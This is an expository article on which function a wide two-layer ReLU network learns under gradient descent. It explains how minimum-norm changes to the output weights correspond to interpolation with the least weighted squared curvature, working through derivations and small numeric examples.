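# The function a wide two-layer ReLU network learns: from minimum-norm output weights to minimum-curvature interpolation

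## Two-layer ReLU networks and the choice among functions that fit

A two-layer ReLU network is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. It takes in a number, applies many copies of the same bent-line function to it, and returns a weighted sum of the results. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Such a network usually has far more weights than there are examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights match the examples perfectly, but these settings can give different outputs everywhere else. The network's output for a new input therefore depends on which setting the training procedure finds. Researchers call the procedure's preference for some settings over others its *implicit bias*, because the preference is not written into the training objective.

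Montúfar (2024), in the lecture *Implicit Biases*, points out that networks with more parameters than examples can fit even random labels, and that most of their perfect fits do badly on new data. Yet networks trained in practice often do well. In linear regression, gradient descent converges to the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, a result that *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) traces to work from 1996. Under certain conditions, a similar rule about weights holds for wide two-layer ReLU networks, and it translates exactly into a rule about the shape of the learned curve.

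### The network and its graph

With a single input $x$, the network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k \max(0,\; w_k x + b_k) + b_0 .$$

The function $\max(0, z)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. Each of the $n$ terms in the sum is a *hidden unit*, and $n$ is the *width* of the network. Unit $k$ has an input weight $w_k$, a bias $b_k$ and an output weight $a_k$, and $b_0$ is a constant, so the network has $3n + 1$ adjustable numbers. "Two-layer" refers to the layers of weights. The input weights and biases form the first layer, and the output weights form the second. Many papers call the same network "shallow" or "one-hidden-layer".

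A single unit has a graph like a hinge, flat at zero on one side and a sloping straight line on the other. The bend sits where $w_k x + b_k$ changes sign, at

$$c_k = -\frac{b_k}{w_k},$$

and this input is the unit's *breakpoint*. If $w_k$ is positive, the unit is off to the left of $c_k$ and has slope $a_k w_k$ to the right, so the slope changes by $a_k w_k$ at the breakpoint. If $w_k$ is negative, the unit is on to the left, with slope $a_k w_k$, and off to the right. The slope then goes from $a_k w_k$ to zero, a change of $-a_k w_k$. Both cases fit one formula: reading from left to right, the slope changes by $a_k |w_k|$. (A unit with $w_k = 0$ has no breakpoint and only adds a constant.)

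The network is a sum of hinges, so its graph consists of straight pieces that meet at the breakpoints, with at most $n$ bends. In *Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks as Splines*, Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2022) describe each unit by its breakpoint, its slope change and its orientation, which is the side of the breakpoint where the unit is active. This makes it easy to read off the second derivative $f''(x)$, the rate at which the slope changes. Here, "curvature" means $f''$. For a network of finite width, it is zero everywhere except for a spike of size $a_k |w_k|$ at each breakpoint $c_k$.

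The direction a unit faces does not affect the bend it contributes. Since $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$, swapping a right-facing unit for a left-facing one with the same breakpoint and slope change only adds or subtracts a straight line. The curvature therefore determines the function up to a straight line, which the network must also produce with the same units.

### Training

The training data are pairs $(x_j, y_j)$ of an input and its target output. The *squared error* is the sum of $(f(x_j) - y_j)^2$ over all the pairs. At each step, gradient descent moves the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error reaches zero, the network's function is an *interpolant*, meaning that its graph passes through every training point.

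Training usually starts from randomly drawn weights. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) analyses a setting in which the typical size of the input weights and biases does not depend on the width $n$, while the output weights shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The untrained network already computes a function, the *initial function*, whose graph has many bends, most of them tiny. Sahs and colleagues calculated that under the common "He" initialization, the sum of the squared slope changes at these bends averages 4 at every width, so a typical slope change in a network of 1,000 units is about 0.06. The simplest statements of the theory assume instead that the units start in pairs that cancel each other, which makes the initial function exactly zero.

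### Parameter space and function space

A unit with $w = 2$, $b = -1$, $a = 3$ computes $3\max(0, 2x - 1)$, and a unit with $w = 6$, $b = -3$, $a = 1$ computes $\max(0, 6x - 3)$. These are the same function, which is zero up to $x = 1/2$ and rises with slope 6 after it.

The set of all weight settings is the *parameter space*, and the set of all input-output functions is the *function space*. The two units are different points in parameter space but the same point in function space. In general, multiplying $w_k$ and $b_k$ by any positive number and dividing $a_k$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged, and so does renumbering the units. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such symmetries across many network designs. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that two-layer ReLU networks typically have no symmetries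 beyond these two. The exceptions come from groups of units that add up to a straight line. For instance, $\max(0, x - c) - \max(0, c - x) + c$ equals $x$ for every value of $c$, because the two bends cancel.

Because units can be rescaled, which of the two counts as "smaller" depends on which weights one includes. The squares of all three numbers add up to 14 for the first unit and 46 for the second, but the squared output weight alone is 9 for the first and 1 for the second. A rule such as "training prefers small weights" therefore does not determine which functions are preferred until one specifies which weights count and which stay fixed. If the input weights and biases keep their initial values and only the output weights change, rescaling is no longer possible, and the size of the change in the output weights becomes a usable measure. If all the weights can change, a different measure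 applies, and it favours different functions.

### Three points and three curves

The data for a small example are the points $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Here are three interpolants:

| Interpolant | Formula | Value at −0.5 | Value at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | $1 - \lvert x \rvert$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Parabola | $1 - x^2$ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Oscillating curve | $1 - x^2 + 5\sin(5\pi x)$ | −4.25 | 5.75 |

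All three functions have zero squared error. The sine term is zero at each of the three data points, so changing its coefficient from 5 to 500 would still give a perfect fit.

A ReLU network can produce the tent exactly with two units, as $1 - \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$. Both units have their breakpoint at 0, and each changes the slope by $-1$, so the slope goes from 1 to $-1$. No finite network can produce the parabola exactly, because its graph has no straight pieces, but a network can approximate it with small changes of slope at many points. Twenty units, two of them sharing the breakpoint at 0, are enough to make the slope change by $-0.2$ at each of $-0.9, -0.8, \ldots, 0.9$. The resulting function passes through all three data points and stays within 0.0025 of the parabola between them. A network can approximate the oscillating curve just as accurately, but it needs more units.

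Making the network wider therefore does not rule out bad fits. Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2019) note in *How (Implicit) Regularization of ReLU Neural Networks Characterizes the Learned Function* that once a network has at least as many hidden units as there are data points, some of its perfect fits exceed 9,999 in absolute value on more than 99% of the interval from −1 to 1. They illustrate the problem with eleven data points that a straight line and a violently oscillating curve both fit exactly. Any engineer would pick the line, but both have zero squared error on the data.

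### The result and its history

If training in effect changes only the output weights, gradient descent ends at the fit whose output weights have moved least from where they started. For a wide network, this fit can also be described in terms of functions alone. Among all functions that pass through the data, it is the one whose difference from the initial function has the least total squared curvature, with curvature penalized more in regions with few breakpoints. (The complete statement also includes a penalty for overall slope and offset.) Jin and Montúfar proved that the gap between the trained network and the predicted curve shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the network's width, so a network four times as wide should come about twice as close.

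Because the penalty squares the second derivative, it is larger when bending is concentrated than when the same amount of bending is spread out. With a zero initial function and evenly spread breakpoints, the penalty rules out the tent, which does all its bending at a single point, and the oscillating curve, which bends sharply everywhere. The wide network learns a smooth arch closer to the parabola than to the tent.

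The result took about five years to reach this form. In February 2019 Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, asked a related question about how small the weights of both layers can be if the network must compute a given function. Their answer depends mainly on the integral of $|f''|$, without the square. Joining the data points with straight lines, which gives the tent in the example, is among the fits with the smallest integral. A few months later Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, found both behaviours in the same network. When the input weights start out much larger than the output weights, training minimises a weighted squared curvature and can yield a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. At the opposite extreme, the breakpoints gather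 at data points and the fit tends towards straight lines. Heiss and colleagues, also in 2019, froze the first layer and proved that the trained function converges to what they called a "slightly adapted" spline. In 2020 Jin and Montúfar proved a theorem that covers training of all the weights, initial functions other than zero, and several inputs. The journal version, Jin and Montufar (2023), adds stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step. Their theorem required either subtracting a suitable straight line from the data first or giving the network a direct connection from input to output. Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, revised in 2025, removed this requirement and found that without it the network returns the natural cubic spline only for very particular data. They wrote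 that earlier papers, including that of Heiss and colleagues, had overlooked this. The criticism is only partly fair to Heiss and colleagues. Their adapted spline has its own boundary conditions, and they had already noticed that when every label equals one, the trained network gives a U-shape outside the data, where a plain spline would be flat.

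## Why gradient descent on the output weights finds the smallest change

Suppose training changes only the output weights $a_k$ and leaves every input weight $w_k$ and bias $b_k$ at its initial value. The breakpoints then stay fixed, and training can only change each hinge's steepness or turn it upside down. Ordinary training can change all the weights, and how well this assumption describes it is a separate question.

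Write $\phi_k(x) = \max(0, w_k x + b_k)$ for the output of unit $k$, and collect the outputs of all $n$ units at the input $x$ into a list $\phi(x)$, the *feature vector* of $x$. If the constant $b_0$ also stays fixed, and for simplicity equals zero, the network is

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k \phi_k(x) = a \cdot \phi(x).$$

The network's output is linear in the output weights, though it is still a bent curve as a function of $x$. Fitting these weights is therefore ordinary linear regression on the units' outputs. With $m$ data points, a perfect fit must satisfy the $m$ equations $a \cdot \phi(x_j) = y_j$ in the $n$ unknown weights.

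### The proof

Take half the squared error as the quantity to minimise, which saves a factor of 2. A gradient step of size $\eta$ is then

$$a_{t+1} = a_t - \eta \sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j\, \phi(x_j), \qquad r_j = a_t \cdot \phi(x_j) - y_j .$$

Each step adds a multiple of each feature vector $\phi(x_j)$ to the output weights. The multiples change as the errors $r_j$ change, but the feature vectors stay the same. After any number of steps, the total change $a_t - a_0$ is therefore a linear combination of the $m$ feature vectors, so it lies in their *span*. With 1,000 units and 10 data points, gradient descent can move the output weights in at most 10 independent directions out of 1,000.

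To see when the error reaches zero, stack the feature vectors as the rows of an $m \times n$ matrix $\Phi$ and let $K = \Phi\Phi^\top$, the $m \times m$ matrix whose entries are the products $\phi(x_i) \cdot \phi(x_j)$. Multiplying the update by $\Phi$ gives a rule for the vector of errors:

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta K)\, r_t .$$

Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The error goes to zero if this factor lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$ for every eigenvalue. That requires a step size $\eta$ below $2/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, and no zero eigenvalues. The second requirement, the *rank condition*, means that the $m$ feature vectors must be linearly independent.

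Only one perfect fit differs from $a_0$ by a linear combination of feature vectors. If two did, their difference $d$ would also be a linear combination of feature vectors. Both fits give the same outputs on the data, so $\phi(x_j) \cdot d = 0$ for every $j$. Since $d$ is a combination of the $\phi(x_j)$, it follows that $d \cdot d = 0$, so $d = 0$ and the two fits are the same. Gradient descent converges to this fit, which we call $a_\infty$.

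Any other perfect fit has the form $a_\infty + d$, with $d$ perpendicular to all the feature vectors and hence to $a_\infty - a_0$. By Pythagoras,

$$\|a_\infty + d - a_0\|^2 = \|a_\infty - a_0\|^2 + \|d\|^2 ,$$

so every other fit is farther from the start. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give the span argument in a few lines. Jin and Montúfar prove a version for finite steps and general losses. As written, their theorem assumes a loss whose value changes at a bounded rate, which excludes squared error. The proof, however, uses a bound on how fast the loss's derivative changes, which squared error does satisfy, and their separate calculation for squared error leads to the same end point.

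That end point has a closed form:

$$a_\infty = a_0 + \Phi^{+}(y - \Phi a_0), \qquad \Phi^{+} = \Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}.$$

The vector $y - \Phi a_0$ contains the difference between the target and the untrained network's output at each data point. Multiplying a vector of desired outputs by $\Phi^{+}$, the *pseudoinverse* of $\Phi$, gives the smallest-norm weights that produce those outputs.

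Because $K$ adds up contributions from all the units, its largest eigenvalue grows roughly in proportion to the width, so the largest safe step shrinks like $1/n$. In their experiments, Jin and Montúfar halved the learning rate until the loss began to fall, and the resulting rate was inversely proportional to the width.

As for the rank condition, they remark that it almost always holds once there are at least as many weights as data points. ReLU units do allow simple exceptions. If every unit is off at some data point, its feature vector is zero. If all the breakpoints lie outside the range of the data, each unit is straight across that range, and no number of units will fit the three points $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. When the rank condition fails but a perfect fit still exists, gradient descent again ends at the closest one. When none exists, it ends at the closest of the weight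 settings with the least error. (In both cases the pseudoinverse needs its more general definition, because $K$ has no inverse.)

### An example with two units

Suppose a network has the units $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x+1)$ and is trained on a single data point, $(1, 1)$. At $x = 1$ the units return 1 and 2, so the feature vector is $(1, 2)$, and the output weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ fit the point perfectly if $a_1 + 2a_2 = 1$. The solutions form a line in the plane of output weights, and gradient descent can move the weights only along the direction $(1, 2)$, which is perpendicular to that line.

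Here $K$ is the single number $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, so the step size must be below $0.4$. With $\eta = 0.1$, each step halves the error. Starting from $(0, 0)$, the weights go to $(0.1, 0.2)$, then $(0.15, 0.3)$, and converge to $(0.2, 0.4)$. At $\eta = 0.4$, they alternate between $(0, 0)$ and $(0.4, 0.8)$ forever.

From $(0, 1)$, the untrained network returns 2 at the data point, which is 1 too much. The correction is the previous one with its sign reversed, and the weights end at $(-0.2, 0.6)$. From $(1, 0)$, the network already returns 1, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change.

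| Starting weights | Final weights | Squared distance moved | Sum of squared final weights | Output at $x=0$ | Output at $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All three networks fit the data point perfectly but differ elsewhere. The last has five times the sum of squared weights of the first, because gradient descent minimises the distance from the starting weights rather than the size of the weights. The two are equivalent only when the starting weights are zero.

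### The initial function remains in the answer

In terms of functions, training adds to the initial function $f_0$ the smallest correction that removes its errors on the data. Whatever $f_0$ does between the data points stays in the result unless the correction happens to cancel it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, derived a formula for what is left:

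$$f_\infty = F_y + \left(f_0 - F_{f_0}\right).$$

Here $F_y$ is the function that training from zero would learn from the actual targets, and $F_{f_0}$ is the function it would learn if the targets were the initial function's values at the $m$ data points. The bracket is the part of $f_0$ that the network cannot reconstruct from those values. In the example that starts at $(0, 1)$, the bracket is the function with output weights $(-0.4, 0.2)$. It equals zero at the data point, 0.2 at $x = 0$ and $-0.2$ at $x = 2$, which are the gaps between the first two rows of the table.

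Zhang and colleagues worked with networks that are linear in all their weights near their initial values, but the algebra is the same, with more features. They tested the formula on an actual ReLU network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, trained from large initial weights on ten points of the curve $\sin(4x)$. The trained function fluctuated between the data points, and the formula predicted its values accurately.

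They also proved that if the random initial function has mean zero, the expected squared error equals the squared error from starting at the zero function plus the average squared size of the bracket. A random initial function therefore cannot help on average, although one chosen to resemble the target might. The added error shrinks as more data points constrain the function.

When only the output weights train, setting them to zero avoids the problem. If the other weights train as well, starting all the weights near zero makes training very slow, because zero is a saddle point of the error. Zhang and colleagues instead proposed *antisymmetric initialisation*, which copies a randomly initialised network and subtracts the copy's output from the original's, with each output multiplied by $\sqrt{1/2}$. The two halves cancel at the start, so the initial function is exactly zero, yet every weight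 has its usual random size. The halves then separate, because each gradient step pushes them in opposite directions. The factor $\sqrt{1/2}$ keeps $K$ the same as in the original network.

Chizat and Bach's earlier "doubling trick" duplicates the units of the last hidden layer with opposite output weights and leaves the factor out. Zhang and colleagues point out that in deep networks this eliminates the early layers' contribution to $K$. In a two-layer network it only doubles $K$, which halves the largest safe step and does not change the learned function. For the start $(0, 1)$, the originals have output weights 0 and 1, and the copies have 0 and $-1$. Training changes the originals' weights to 0.1 and 1.2 and the copies' to 0.1 and $-0.8$. Some of these weights are large, but the two pairs add up to 0.2 and 0.4, which gives the same function as a zero start.

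Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to predict Boston house prices, using 400 properties for training and 106 for testing. The test error was much smaller with antisymmetric initialisation than without it.

### Changes that lead to the same fit

The proof uses only the facts that the error reaches zero and that every step is a combination of feature vectors, so any method that meets both conditions ends at the same weights.

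The argument also holds for mini-batches, because a step computed from a random part of the data combines fewer feature vectors but stays in the span. Step sizes can vary for the same reason. The argument also allows momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. Gunasekar and colleagues state this for weights that start at zero, but the argument works from any starting weights as long as the first step carries no momentum.

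Other losses can give the same fit. For any differentiable loss, the chain rule makes the gradient a weighted sum of the $\phi(x_j)$, and only the coefficients depend on the loss. If the loss has its unique minimum where the prediction equals the target, as squared error and the fourth power of the error both do, gradient descent that reaches this minimum ends at the same fit. Zhang and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units on four data points, using squared error in one run and the fourth power in the other. From the same initial weights, the two trained functions overlapped very well at all 500 test inputs.

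### Changes that lead to a different fit

Classification losses such as the logistic loss keep falling as the correct answer's score rises, so they have no minimum at finite weights. The weights grow without limit instead of converging to a closest fit, but their direction does converge. For almost all data that a linear rule can separate, it approaches the direction with the largest margin, which keeps the nearest data point as far as possible from the decision boundary. This direction does not depend on the starting weights. In the two-unit example, with 1 as the label of a class, the weights grow along $(1, 2)$ from any starting point, and the initial function becomes negligible by comparison.

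A different optimiser can change the answer even for squared error. *Sign descent* uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount. In the example it moves along $(1, 1)$ and ends at $(1/3, 1/3)$. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves that this method finds the fit whose largest weight is smallest when there is a single data point and the weights start at zero. From another start, it minimises the largest change.

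They use sign descent as a stand-in for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately. The substitution is unnecessary here, because a lemma in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) covers the example directly and implies that Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp all end at $(1/3, 1/3)$ when started from zero. Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the update across the directions of a weight matrix, ends at $(0.2, 0.4)$ in the idealised form that Qu and colleagues analyse. With one output, the matrix is a single row, so Muon only rescales the gradient's length.

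Gunasekar and colleagues show that an optimiser does not always find the fit closest to its starting weights in its own measure of distance. With two data points and three weights, they ran steepest descent for a norm between the sum of absolute values and the Euclidean length. The end point depended on the step size, and even with infinitely small steps it was not the closest fit in that norm.

The solution closest to minimum norm is not always the most accurate. On a classification problem built as a counterexample, *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) reports that gradient descent came within about $10^{-16}$ of the minimum-norm solution and classified 63% of cases correctly. Adam ended about 0.10 away and classified 91% correctly, while a variant of AdaGrad ended about 0.99 away and classified 100% correctly. Because the problem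 was designed to produce this result, it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the minimum-norm property doesn't guarantee accuracy.

A cleaner generalisation holds for *mirror descent*, which *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023) describes as an extension of gradient descent to other geometries. It takes its steps in a transformed copy of the weights, $\nabla\psi(a)$, where $\psi$ is a convex function called the potential. The change in the transformed weights lies in the span of the feature vectors, and the same reasoning shows that the method ends at the fit with the smallest *Bregman divergence* from the start,

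$$D_\psi(a, a_0) = \psi(a) - \psi(a_0) - \nabla\psi(a_0) \cdot (a - a_0).$$

With $\psi(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|a\|^2$, this is half the squared distance, and the method is gradient descent. With the entropy potential $\sum_k (a_k \log a_k - a_k)$, the transformed weights are the logarithms of the weights. In the two-unit example, mirror descent with this potential goes from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.5, 0.25)$, whereas gradient descent from the same start ends at $(0.6, 0.2)$. Liang and Montúfar showed that this difference disappears for many potentials in very wide networks.

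Even gradient descent on squared error finds a different fit if the trained numbers are not the output weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) works through the case where each weight is the square of a trained number. When those numbers start very small, gradient descent approaches the non-negative fit with the smallest sum of weights instead of the smallest sum of squares. In the two-unit example that fit is $(0, 0.5)$, so the first unit drops out of the network.

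## From the size of the weights to the bending of the function

The smallest-change rule picks out one list of output weights, but a list of a thousand numbers gives little idea of the curve they draw. For a network with a single input and an initial function of zero, the rule has an exact counterpart that mentions only the curve. Write $\delta_k$ for the total change in the output weight of unit $k$. The trained network is

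$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \delta_k \max(0,\; w_k x + b_k),$$

because the initial output weights cancel out, and gradient descent minimises $\sum_k \delta_k^2$ among the changes that fit the data. Reading from left to right, the slope of $f$ changes by $\delta_k |w_k|$ at the breakpoint $c_k$.

### Sharing a bend

Suppose the slope must rise by 1 near some input, and the units that switch there all have input weights of 1 or $-1$. If one unit makes the whole bend, its output weight changes by 1, and the sum of squared changes is 1. If ten units with almost the same breakpoint share the bend equally, each output weight changes by 0.1, and the sum is $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$. Sharing a bend among more units reduces this sum, so the same bend adds less to it where breakpoints are dense.

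The input weights also affect how much the output weights must change. A unit with $w = 2$ needs an output-weight change of only 0.5 to make a bend of 1, and the square of that change is 0.25. If it shares the bend with a unit that has $w = 1$, the changes must satisfy $\delta_1 + 2\delta_2 = 1$. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is $(0.2, 0.4)$, for which the sum is 0.2. The output weight of the unit with the larger input weight changes twice as much as the other, and that unit makes four fifths of the bend. In general, the smallest sum of squared changes that lets a group of units make a bend of size $s$ is $s^2 / \sum w_k^2$, where the sum in the denominator runs over the group.

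This formula nearly gives the whole result. Cut the input axis into strips of small width $h$. In a wide network, the strip at $x$ contains about $n\,p(x)\,h$ breakpoints, where $p$ is the density of breakpoints. Let $\mathbb{E}[w^2 \mid x]$ be the mean squared input weight of the units that switch at $x$. Across the strip the slope has to change by $f''(x)\,h$, so the strip costs

$$\frac{(f''(x)\,h)^2}{n\,p(x)\,\mathbb{E}[w^2 \mid x]\,h} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{f''(x)^2}{\zeta(x)}\,h, \qquad \zeta(x) = p(x)\,\mathbb{E}[w^2 \mid x].$$

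Adding up the strips gives $\frac{1}{n}\int f''(x)^2/\zeta(x)\,dx$. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every function, so it does not affect which function minimizes the total.

One example is a network of 1,000 units with input weights of $\pm 1$ and breakpoints evenly spaced from −2 to 2. The sums below leave out, for now, the contribution of any straight line the units must also produce. To follow the parabola $1 - x^2$ between −1 and 1, the network changes its slope by $-0.008$ at each of 500 breakpoints, so the squared output weights sum to $500 \times 0.008^2 = 0.032$. The integral gives the same value, since the squared curvature integrates to 8, $\zeta$ is $1/4$, and $8 \times 4 / 1000 = 0.032$. The tent $1 - |x|$ needs a slope change of $-2$ at one breakpoint, which gives a sum of 4. Doubling the width halves the parabola's sum but leaves the tent's sum at 4.

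However, spreading the bending evenly over the whole interval does not always minimize the integral of squared curvature. The parabola through $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ bends evenly from $-1$ to $1$, and its integral is 8. A curve through the same points can instead bend evenly near zero and be straight elsewhere. Its integral is about 42 if the bending occupies a width of 0.1, but only 7.1 if the width is 1.

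### The derivation

The strip argument treats the number of units in a strip as if it varied smoothly. Jin and Montúfar make the argument exact by replacing the sum over units with an average over the distribution that supplies the initial input weights and biases. Let $\alpha_k = n\delta_k$ be the scaled change in each output weight. Then

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \alpha_k \max(0,\; w_k x + b_k), \qquad \sum_k \delta_k^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \alpha_k^2\right).$$

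Both expressions now contain averages over the units. As the network gets wider, these averages approach expectations over a random unit:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(w,b)\,\max(0,\; wx+b)\big], \qquad \text{cost} = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(w,b)^2\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a function that assigns a scaled change to every possible unit. The factor $n$ keeps it from shrinking to zero, because each unit's change is of order $1/n$ when the total change is spread across $n$ units.

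Next, differentiate $f$ twice. Each hinge becomes a spike of area $|w|$ at its breakpoint $c$, and averaging over a continuous distribution of breakpoints blends the spikes into an ordinary function:

$$f''(x) = p(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\,|w| \;\big|\; c = x\big].$$

The curvature at $x$ thus depends only on the units that switch at $x$. Many choices of $\alpha$ give the same curvature, and the cheapest one can be found separately for each breakpoint. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of an average product is at most the product of the average squares:

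$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\alpha |w| \mid c = x]\big)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 \mid c = x]\;\mathbb{E}[w^2 \mid c = x].$$

The left-hand side equals $(f''(x)/p(x))^2$. Dividing by the mean squared input weight, multiplying by $p(x)$ and integrating over $x$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2] \;\ge\; \int \frac{f''(x)^2}{\zeta(x)}\,dx .$$

The two sides are equal when $\alpha$ is proportional to $|w|$ among the units at each breakpoint, with $\alpha = f''(c)\,|w|/\zeta(c)$. The same rule split the bend in the two-unit example. The integral is therefore exactly the smallest squared norm of any output weights that produce that curvature.

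The distribution of the initial weights determines $\zeta$. If $p_{w,b}$ is the joint density of input weights and biases, then

$$\zeta(x) = \int |w|^3\, p_{w,b}(w, -wx)\,dw .$$

Two of the three factors of $|w|$ come from the squared input weight. The third comes from converting biases into breakpoints, since moving a breakpoint changes the bias by $|w|$ times the distance moved. The curvature penalty is $1/\zeta(x)$, and its shape depends on the initialisation.

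### Representation cost

The derivation splits one minimisation into two. The *representation cost* of a function is the smallest weight cost at which the network can produce it:

$$R(f) = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2] \;:\; \alpha \text{ produces } f\,\big\}.$$

Whether a set of weights fits the data depends only on the function it produces. We can therefore first find the smallest-norm weights that produce each function, and then, among the functions that fit the data, find the one whose weights have the smallest norm.

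Liang and Montúfar prove this step for any strictly convex cost on a linear space of weights (their Proposition 12). The lowest-cost weights that fit the data are also the lowest-cost weights for the function they produce, because all weights that produce that function fit the data. No other function that fits the data can have a lower representation cost, because its lowest-cost weights would then fit the data at a cost below the minimum. The remaining step, calculating $R$ for a particular network and cost, is usually the hard part.

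The same reasoning works when the function does not have to pass through every point. Heiss and colleagues study networks with a random first layer and a *ridge penalty*, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared output weights to the training error. They prove that, for wide networks and fairly general measures of error, this penalty acts on the function as a weighted penalty on its squared second derivative.

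A different weight cost leads to a different cost on functions, as mirror descent shows. In a very wide network each output weight moves so little that any smooth potential looks quadratic, which is why so many potentials lead to the same function as gradient descent. Liang and Montúfar prevent this by multiplying the change in each weight by $n$ before applying the potential. For units that compute $|wx + b|$ with $|w| = 1$, the representation cost then becomes

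$$\int D_\phi\!\left(\frac{f''(x)}{2p(x)},\,0\right) p(x)\,dx ,$$

where $\phi$ is the potential for a single weight and $D_\phi$ is its Bregman divergence. With $\phi(z) = z^2$ this is again a weighted squared curvature, $\int f''(x)^2/(4p(x))\,dx$. With $\phi(z) = z^4 + z^2$ large curvature costs more, and the learned function has fewer extreme bends. Their theorem requires the potential to contain a large enough quadratic part, though in their experiments the prediction also held when that part was fairly small.

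### The straight line that curvature leaves open

Curvature determines a function only up to a straight line, so the smallest-norm weights for a given curvature produce just one of the many functions that share it. To add a line without adding curvature, the network has to change left-facing and right-facing units in opposite directions, which also adds to the norm. The full representation cost therefore includes more than the curvature integral.

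Jin and Montúfar set this extra cost aside by adding a term $ux + v$ to the network and leaving $u$ and $v$ out of the cost. Their central result for one input, Theorem 13, assumes that no input weight is exactly zero, that the mean squared input weight is finite, that the breakpoints have a density, and that all the data points lie where $\zeta$ is positive. Under these conditions, the cheapest fit solves

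$$\min_h \int_S \frac{h''(x)^2}{\zeta(x)}\,dx \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_j) = y_j \text{ for every } j ,$$

where $S$ is the part of the data's range in which $\zeta$ is positive. Outside $S$ the function is straight.

The proof uses both halves of the Cauchy–Schwarz argument. Suppose some other function fitted the data with a smaller curvature integral than the network's function. Setting $\alpha$ proportional to $|w|$ would produce that function, up to an unpenalized straight line, with output weights whose squared norm equals its integral. The squared norm of the network's output weights is at least the integral of the network's function, so those weights would not have the minimum norm, which is a contradiction. The function is straight beyond the outermost data points because replacing a curved end with its tangent line removes curvature without changing the fit.

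A direct connection from input to output can supply the line while adding almost nothing to the weight norm, but Liang and Montúfar note that this connection must then learn much faster than the other weights.

### From finite networks to the limit

The integral of squared curvature is infinite for every finite ReLU network with a bend, because the network's second derivative consists of delta functions. The integral therefore cannot measure the size of a finite network's output weights. It describes finite networks only in the limit of increasing width, and in that limit the functions' values converge, not their second derivatives.

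Jin and Montúfar prove the limit in their Theorem 12. They compare the smallest-change fit of a network with $n$ randomly drawn units to the corresponding fit with infinitely many units. If the fourth powers of the input weights and biases have finite averages, then with high probability the largest gap between the two functions on any bounded interval is of order $n^{-1/2}$.

The reason for this rate is that both fits come from a small system of equations. In each case the best weights have the form

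$$\alpha(w,b) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_j \max(0,\; w x_j + b),$$

which is the span property of gradient descent written for a continuum of units. The $m$ coefficients $\lambda_j$ solve $m$ linear equations, one per data point. The numbers in these equations are averages of $\max(0, wx_i+b)\max(0, wx_j+b)$, taken over the $n$ sampled units in one case and over the whole distribution in the other. An average of $n$ independent samples typically misses the expectation by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$. This error carries over to the coefficients and from there to the function. There are still only $m$ equations however wide the network is.

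The theorem gives a rate but no constant. If two inputs are almost equal, two of the equations are nearly identical, and small sampling errors can cause large errors in the coefficients. The width needed for a given accuracy therefore depends on the data.

Jin and Montúfar tested the prediction on five evenly spaced points whose outputs alternate between 1.5 and 0.5. For normally distributed input weights and biases, they solved the curvature problem numerically on a grid that divides the interval from −2 to 2 into 200 pieces. They then trained networks of increasing width, five times each. As the width increased, the largest difference between the trained network and the numerical solution shrank at about the predicted rate.

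### The same rule as a kernel norm

The averages in those equations define a function of two inputs,

$$K(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; wx+b)\,\max(0,\; wx'+b)\big],$$

known as the *random-feature kernel*. It is large when the same units respond strongly to both inputs. Substituting the best $\alpha$ into the formula for $f$ gives

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_j K(x_j, x),$$

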